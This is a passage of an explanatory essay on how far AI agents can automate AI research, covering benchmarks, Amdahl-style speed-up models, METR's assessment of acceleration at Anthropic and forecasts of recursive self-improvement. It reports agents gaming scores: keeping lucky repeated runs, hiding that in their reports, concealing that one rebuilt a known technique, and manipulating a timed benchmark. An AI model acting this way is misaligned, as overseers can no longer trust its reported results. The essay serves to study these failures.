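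8. They switched the dataset to ImageNet.
9. They ended the project after 18 experiments on ImageNet.

They also spent one or two hours a day watching for failures while the agent was active. For example, it twice tried to train a network on the cluster's shared login computer before they installed a script to prevent it.

Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic and say the agent made all the tactical decisions. This is accurate, but some of the strategic decisions were a large part of the research. People noticed that progress had stalled and decided what kind of idea to look for next and when to stop. The agent later tried versions of all five directions that people had listed.

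The agent changed code in 2 of its first 42 experiments and, after the third intervention, in 16 of the next 21. In that intervention, people gave it research papers, permission to edit code and new instructions at the same time, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the increase.

The reminder in step 4 was also useful. Blending pairs of training images had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but increased it on CIFAR-100. The agent had carried over its old settings and needed several experiments to correct them.

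All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't give a human researcher the same task or run a random search over the same settings. A second run might have found a different design or stalled at a different point.

### Looking for a technique that people had already found

To do research, an agent has to find ideas that are both new and effective. This ability is hard to test, since nobody knows beforehand whether there is a good new idea to find. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI that avoids this problem. Agents try to match a recent discovery that the models haven't seen.

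The discovery was SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a technique for improving a language model after its main training, in which the model trains itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method, and asked it to find a new technique that worked better. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

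Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If SDPO raised a score by 10 points and the agent's technique raised it by 2, the agent would get 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the improvements that were within the rules, Sol's result fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

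Both agents reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest scores, which selects for luck. Their logs show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its final report, it mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some of the scores. Sol didn't mention them at all in its report.

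The reports also overstated how new the techniques were. They described the mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing methods the agents had started from. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, but a reader would have needed to check the experiments and logs to find out how little the agents had achieved.

Epoch then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report didn't mention this. It had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the published result.

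The agents therefore had trouble executing ideas as well as finding them. Fable 5.1 tried the right idea but dropped it after poor early results. Any agent that judges an idea by its first few experiments runs this risk, because a bug or a badly chosen setting can make a good technique look useless.

InnovationEval sets a high standard because Epoch chose a technique that had already succeeded. We don't know how many researchers looked for something similar and failed. To compare the agents with people, someone would have to give human researchers the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours, and see how many found anything as good as SDPO. The published results also cover only one technique, though Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with others. They say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

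### Stronger results

Agents have done better on problems with a narrow goal and a quick, automatic score. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum asked three models to reduce the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. It trained the network first on copies of the images shrunk to 24 pixels wide, then on the full 32-pixel images. Researchers had long used this method on ImageNet, but Fulcrum found no earlier use of it in public attempts at the CIFAR-10 record.

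This is a good example of what prior knowledge adds. MetaQNN's agent could not have found the method, because it had no way to change the size of the training images. Fable 5 used some form of it in four of its five runs, so the idea didn't depend on one lucky attempt. The older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both considered it but never tried it. Neither could beat the record. When they started from an older, slower program, they mostly adjusted the length of training and other settings.

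Fable 5 also exploited the scoring. It moved some work to before the clock started, resubmitted its program until it was assigned a faster computer, and let the GPU cool for a minute before each timed run. The automatic score showed a 22% improvement. Fulcrum had to examine the changes by hand and repeat the measurement 200 times to establish that the real improvement was 7.6%.

*Autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a 630-line script in which a language model edits training code, runs the experiment and keeps the change if the result improves, according to 新浪网's Chinese news article *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026). The Dublin agent used the same rule for keeping changes. The article also reports that engineers on Amazon's book-recommendation team put the script into production in early 2026. This shows that a company found the method worth trying on a real product, but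 not that the method can produce new research ideas.

The AI Scientist, a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, attempts the whole research process. It generates an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Sakana introduced it in 2024 and published results from an improved version in *Nature* in March 2026. The developers submitted three of the program's papers to reviewers at an academic conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a report by *Nature*. That is an achievement for a program, but it is weaker evidence of good research than it sounds, because reviewers are often overworked, disagree with one another, and usually judge a paper without rerunning its experiments.

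In November 2026, OpenAI said that its agents could complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). The same agents failed about three-quarters of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Broader tests give similar results. *MLS-Bench* tests whether agents can improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement holds in other settings. Across 140 tasks, agents were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones, and were far from reliably beating human designs. In another test, described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* in November 2026, five models had 12 hours each with powerful GPUs to work on 25 research problems, and all five fell short of the target.

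### Computing time compared with MetaQNN

The Dublin project took about as much GPU time as a single MetaQNN search, but used it very differently.

| Project | GPU-days | What the time paid for |
|---|---|---|
| MetaQNN | 80–100 | About 2,700 networks |
| AgentNAS, average per task | 11 | Up to 320 networks, plus full training of the best |
| Dublin agent | 100 | About 100 experiments |
| InnovationEval | 125 per agent | One attempt to find a new technique |

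The AgentNAS figure is an average over its 17 tasks, which ranged from 9 GPU-hours to 29 GPU-days. These totals aren't directly comparable, because a GPU from the 2020s does far more arithmetic in an hour than one from 2016.

MetaQNN spent less than an hour of GPU time on each network, while the Dublin agent completed about 130 substantial training runs averaging 18 GPU-hours each. The agent therefore had far fewer results to learn from than MetaQNN and relied more on what the language model already knew. In AgentNAS, the language model cost less than training the networks. The 17 main runs would have cost about $988 in total at commercial prices, including $220 for the language model.

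Some planned tests are much larger. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark for research agents, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 GPU-hours per run on Nvidia H100 chips, or 242 to 869 GPU-days. These tasks involve training much larger models than those in the table. But more compute alone may not help current agents much, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for the agents it tested.

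### Searching a space and posing a question

A search needs a set of options and a way to score them. People gave MetaQNN both. AgentNAS can write its own options, but people still have to give it a way to score them. In research, somebody also has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it, and whether the answer matters, and a better score doesn't settle those things.

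In the Dublin project, Safdar and Saadeldin wanted to know whether attention between feature maps was enough for a competitive network. The agent compared each design only with its own previous best, so it could keep raising the accuracy without answering that question. Answering it would also require training standard networks under the same conditions.

One way to test agents on questions without a single score is to have experts on the subject grade their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026 by a team that includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, calls this a shadow evaluation. The team gave an agent the central questions from two strong unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade its work. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain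 type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each question.

| Project | Who chose the question | What the system could change | How people judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQNN | People | Layers from a fixed menu | Accuracy |
| AgentNAS | People | The network and the options for the later search | A score for each task |
| Dublin agent | People | Settings and model code | Accuracy |
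| InnovationEval | People | The training technique | Gain over an existing method, then a check of the logs |
| Shadow evaluations | People | The whole project after the question | Grades from researchers who had studied it |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a field chosen by people | The whole project | Peer review |

The agent in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering without help. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days and wrote a plausible review of earlier research. It also caught some of its own false statements and, unlike the agents in InnovationEval, didn't exploit the scoring. But the researchers gave its two papers scores of only 2 and 1 out of 6.

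According to 虎嗅网, the agent settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't reconsider it when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. MetaQNN had different problems, since its agent never had to decide whether a result was worth reporting.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own solutions in mind, which could have made them harder to satisfy. But they also understood the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, argues that most benchmarks miss these weaknesses because they test only tasks whose results are easy to check.

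Some researchers blame the software around the model and think stricter controls would solve part of the problem. The team is still improving that software. But when it repeated the test with a different model and different software, it found the same kinds of failure, so a fault in one setup is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

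## From one automated part to a forecast of AI progress

If AI does part of the work of improving AI, the next system may arrive sooner. If that system is better at the work than the last one, the system after it may arrive sooner still. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows this argument to its end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it hasn't happened and isn't inevitable.

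MetaQNN fits only the first half of the argument. It took over a job that people had done, but the networks it designed classified photographs, while its agent was a table of Q-values. A better classifier didn't make the table any better at choosing layers, so the next search would start with Q-values of 0.5 again. Language models can also do the research that improves them, so a better model can help develop the next one.

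### The gain from automating part of a job

Suppose a fraction s of the time in a project goes to work that a machine can do k times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 1 − s + s/k of its old duration, so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967.

| Share of the work automated (s) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times as fast (k = 10) | Instant |
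|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If choosing layers took a tenth of a research team's time in 2016, a perfect MetaQNN that worked instantly and cost nothing would have made the team 1.11 times as fast. A 100-day project would have taken 90 days, and no further improvement to MetaQNN could have made it shorter than that.

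This ceiling limits compounding too. Better machines raise k, but as long as s stays at a tenth, the total speedup can't pass 1.11. For progress to keep accelerating, machines have to take over more of the work, and by this formula the last parts matter most. Automating the first half of a job doubles its speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Years of modest gains could therefore be followed by a sharp acceleration, which is a reason not to take much comfort from a small early effect.

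### When people change what they work on

The formula holds only if a project needs its different kinds of work in fixed proportions, but researchers can often do more of whatever work has become faster. A common way to model this is the Cobb–Douglas function from economics, in which making a share s of the work k times faster multiplies output by kˢ. If half the work becomes ten times as fast, output rises 3.2 times, compared with 1.8 under the fixed-proportions formula. Output also keeps rising without limit as k grows, so making a tenth of the work a thousand times faster would double it.

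Researchers do seem to shift their effort in this way. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from spring 2026, estimates that AI speeds up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Part of the rise came from people moving to work where AI helps more.

Code output can also overstate how much faster research has become. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, has tried to estimate from figures like this how much the company's researchers have sped up. A commenter on the estimate pointed out that if coding used to take half of people's time, and projects need code and other work in fixed proportions, code output can't more than double. Under the same assumption about proportions, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken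 at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, engineers now write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

That extra code is probably worth less per line, because people tend to do the most valuable work first. Suppose a researcher ranks twelve ideas, and each is worth half as much as the one above it. If the researcher can test all twelve in the time that one used to take, they run twelve times as many experiments but make only about twice as much progress.

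### When experiments wait for chips

A machine-learning idea has little value until somebody has trained a network to test it. If a laboratory's chips are always busy, designing networks faster only increases the number waiting to be tested.

Architecture search is a clear example, because it saved designers' time by spending GPU time. Where MetaQNN's ten GPUs would otherwise have run someone else's experiments, the search delayed that work. If the delay adds a fraction c to the project's original duration, the speed-up becomes

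1 / (1 − s + s/k + c)

If a tenth of the work is fully automated and the automation adds a delay, c, of 5%, the speedup falls from 1.11 to 1.05. A 10% delay cancels the speedup, and a longer one slows the project down. Weight sharing later made c tiny but made the scores less reliable. Using more computation to save designers' time also made sense for any laboratory with idle chips and few designers.

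AI agents are subject to this limit, but they can also loosen it. By catching a bug before a training run starts, or making the training code faster, an agent gets more experiments out of the same chips. Still, someone who forecasts from labour alone will overestimate progress, because ten times as many researchers sharing the same GPUs could not each work at full speed.

### How much architecture contributes to progress

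Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better use of it, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Architecture is one part of algorithmic progress, along with training methods, data selection and reinforcement learning after the main training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

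Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because laboratories use compute to find better algorithms. So even if better algorithms produced a large share of past gains, extra researchers, human or artificial, might not be able to find more of them with the same chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) is the most useful work on where the algorithmic gains came from. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss, but this accounted for less than a factor of 10 of that gain. They found less than another factor of 10 in the literature on other innovations.

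Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, a recurrent architecture, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so small experiments barely show it. By including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930.

Architecture has mattered a great deal, but mainly through one new kind of network, the transformer. MetaQNN arranged convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, which can't be combined into a transformer. Even a search that included attention might have missed the transformer, because searches save compute by scoring small networks after short training, and the transformer's advantage is hardest to see under those conditions.

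### What Google expected in 2017

Google's public hopes for automated design were more about access than speed. In May 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on the company's blog that he hoped hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design neural networks within three to five years, a skill then limited to a few people with doctorates. In their post on the research blog, Le and Zoph hoped that machine-made designs would inspire new types of network and let non-experts create networks for their own needs.

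Google began selling automated model design to customers the following year, and its NASNet beat the best human design on ImageNet. But in June 2017, a month after those posts, a team of mostly Google researchers published the transformer, which they had designed by hand. Far more than hundreds of thousands of developers now build on neural networks, but they mostly adapt or prompt a large model that someone else has trained and seldom design a new one.

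*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) then applied automated search to the transformer, using evolution to look for better versions. The search found one that cut the compute needed to train a language model with 500 million weights to about a quarter. Most of the gain came from two simple changes. The saving is large enough to count against dismissing the method, but people had supplied the design that the search improved.

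### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Adding up automated parts is a poor way to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, because nobody knows what share of the work each part makes up or how well people adapt. The alternative is to measure the rate of progress and ask what changed it. METR, a nonprofit, tried this at Anthropic and published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

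METR worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but didn't otherwise pay them. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models.

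Anthropic's main public measure is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic dated models by when most employees could use them, not by public release, so the trend includes unreleased models. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are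 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the team concluded, from this and from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 they thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

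If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI explains 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 1.67. If the rate rose only to the estimated 1.4, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3. A factor of 1.67 would be a historic change in how fast a technology improves, while 1.3 is closer to what good software tools might do.

Much of the evidence for the higher figure is not public. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, especially about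 the cause, because they can't distinguish AI's help from other changes using the benchmark trend alone.

METR disclosed two other weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Anthropic's own threshold

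Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate, and if automation of research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

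In August, Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

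On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

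It makes sense for a safety rule to count expectations, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is already over. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. For outside forecasters, however, the announcement is a well-informed company's forecast, not a new measurement. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

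### From a doubling to a compounding speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled rate of progress implies a far larger change in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from two sources of capability growth, training compute and better algorithms. Call their contributions per year c and a. If the total doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must improve x times as fast, where

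2(c + a) = c + xa, so x = 2 + c/a

If compute contributed half as much as algorithms in the past, x is 2.5, and if they contributed equally, x is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated supports the lower end.

Progress in algorithms in turn depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas model, so if experiment compute is unchanged, progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is much better than having ten people in place of each researcher.

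In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking but warns that much higher or lower figures are plausible. The result depends heavily on the starting figure for how much progress has sped up. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, x falls to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the labour increase falls to about 3 before the adjustment for harder ideas.

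Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for example, that an advance that used to take a year now takes six months, and each equal advance after that takes half as long as the one before. The times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 12 months. If each advance instead takes 90% as long as the last, the limit on the total is five years. If each takes longer than the last, because ideas get harder faster than AI gets better, progress slows down. The forecast depends almost entirely on the ratio between steps, and we learn little about that ratio from measuring a single doubling, which gives only the length of the first step.

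Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed. On the second, a doubling achieved mostly through extra labour rules out the strictest bottleneck views, which hold that limited compute for experiments would already have prevented such a gain. Compute could still become the limit a bit later, which Davidson had always found the most plausible version of the bottleneck view.

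The third link also looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier to make. Davidson gives the example of reinforcement learning on reasoning. If AI caused less of the speed-up than it seems, this link looks stronger still, because something else must have made progress faster. Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress will follow. Progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithms, like the transformer, show their advantage only at larger scale.

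*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. That analysis is the part of the evidence that matters most for the ratio between steps.

### Other explanations for the doubling

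The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before, without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have contributed much.

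The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated that trend by company and found that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Their trend is roughly straight before and after that break, and about twice as steep after it. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same shift to large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI's, only later.

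This explains the timing well and is compatible with METR's account, since the team thought that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. METR also noted that a slow period at Anthropic before then could make the increase look larger than it was. METR differs on why progress has stayed fast, but its reasons are redacted. A change in training method could have started the acceleration while AI assistance kept it going.

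Other doubts concern the scale itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 30 on one index, and 100, 400 and 900 on an equally defensible index that squares those scores. Both indexes put the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the first and accelerating on the second. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes partly from this problem, because assumptions about the difficulty of the questions stretch or compress parts of the scale.

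Models also become harder to measure as they improve. A test can't measure a model's ability precisely once the model solves nearly all the hardest questions. For this reason, the newsletter Understanding AI warned in 2026 that an apparent acceleration on METR's earlier test could be a statistical artefact. The tests also favour self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) stress that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve quickly.

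Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how well a language model predicts text once its main training is done, before anyone tunes it for tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their loss curves. But pretraining loss leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent gain.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence than any of these. The figure of 12 comes from polls in which people voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as a very rough estimate. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers from people about their own speed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Even an accurate answer would describe only how fast people work, and better models also depend on experiments that may have to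 wait for chips or may fail.

The sceptical explanations weaken the case for a twofold speed-up, but they don't make "no acceleration" the best guess. Nearly all the public estimates show some speed-up, and METR's staff, who saw more than anyone else outside the company, estimated a factor of about 2. Some of the people following this question most closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

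### What should change a forecast

The most informative evidence will be whether the trend bends again. If Anthropic's doubling was a one-time gain from a better training method, its scores should keep rising roughly linearly at the new slope, but if AI's contribution is compounding, the slope should keep increasing. Another year of data from unreleased models would distinguish these explanations better than any further argument about 2025, provided the tests still have questions the models can't answer.

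Measuring progress per unit of experiment compute would help with the bottleneck dispute. If agents choose better experiments, a laboratory should find more improvements per GPU-hour of research. If they mainly help people run more experiments, it will find about as many per GPU-hour as before, or fewer, and the gains will shrink as the chips approach full use. Anthropic could publish a rough index of this rate without revealing the improvements.

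A randomised trial would give better evidence about cause. A company could assign some research projects to teams with its best agents and others to teams with last year's, give both the same compute, and compare the resulting models after a few months. This is expensive, and teams would share ideas, but it would replace a subjective figure of 80% with a measured one. Tests like InnovationEval, where agents have to find a technique they haven't seen, cover the part of the job that people still mostly do.

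A program that automates one component should change a forecast much less, because we would expect to see such programs whether or not AI progress is about to accelerate. Someone in 2017 might have given a 20% chance that AI research would double the pace of progress within ten years, and thought a successful architecture search was 90% likely if it did and 80% likely if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should have raised their estimate from 20% to 22%. If they had instead seen something four times as likely with a doubling as without one, their estimate should have risen to 50%.

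The past rate of progress also reflects many earlier automations. For example, software was computing the gradients for training, which researchers once derived by hand, long before MetaQNN was used to design networks. Such tools helped sustain the trend that people now use as their baseline, so another one is mostly a reason to expect that trend to continue.
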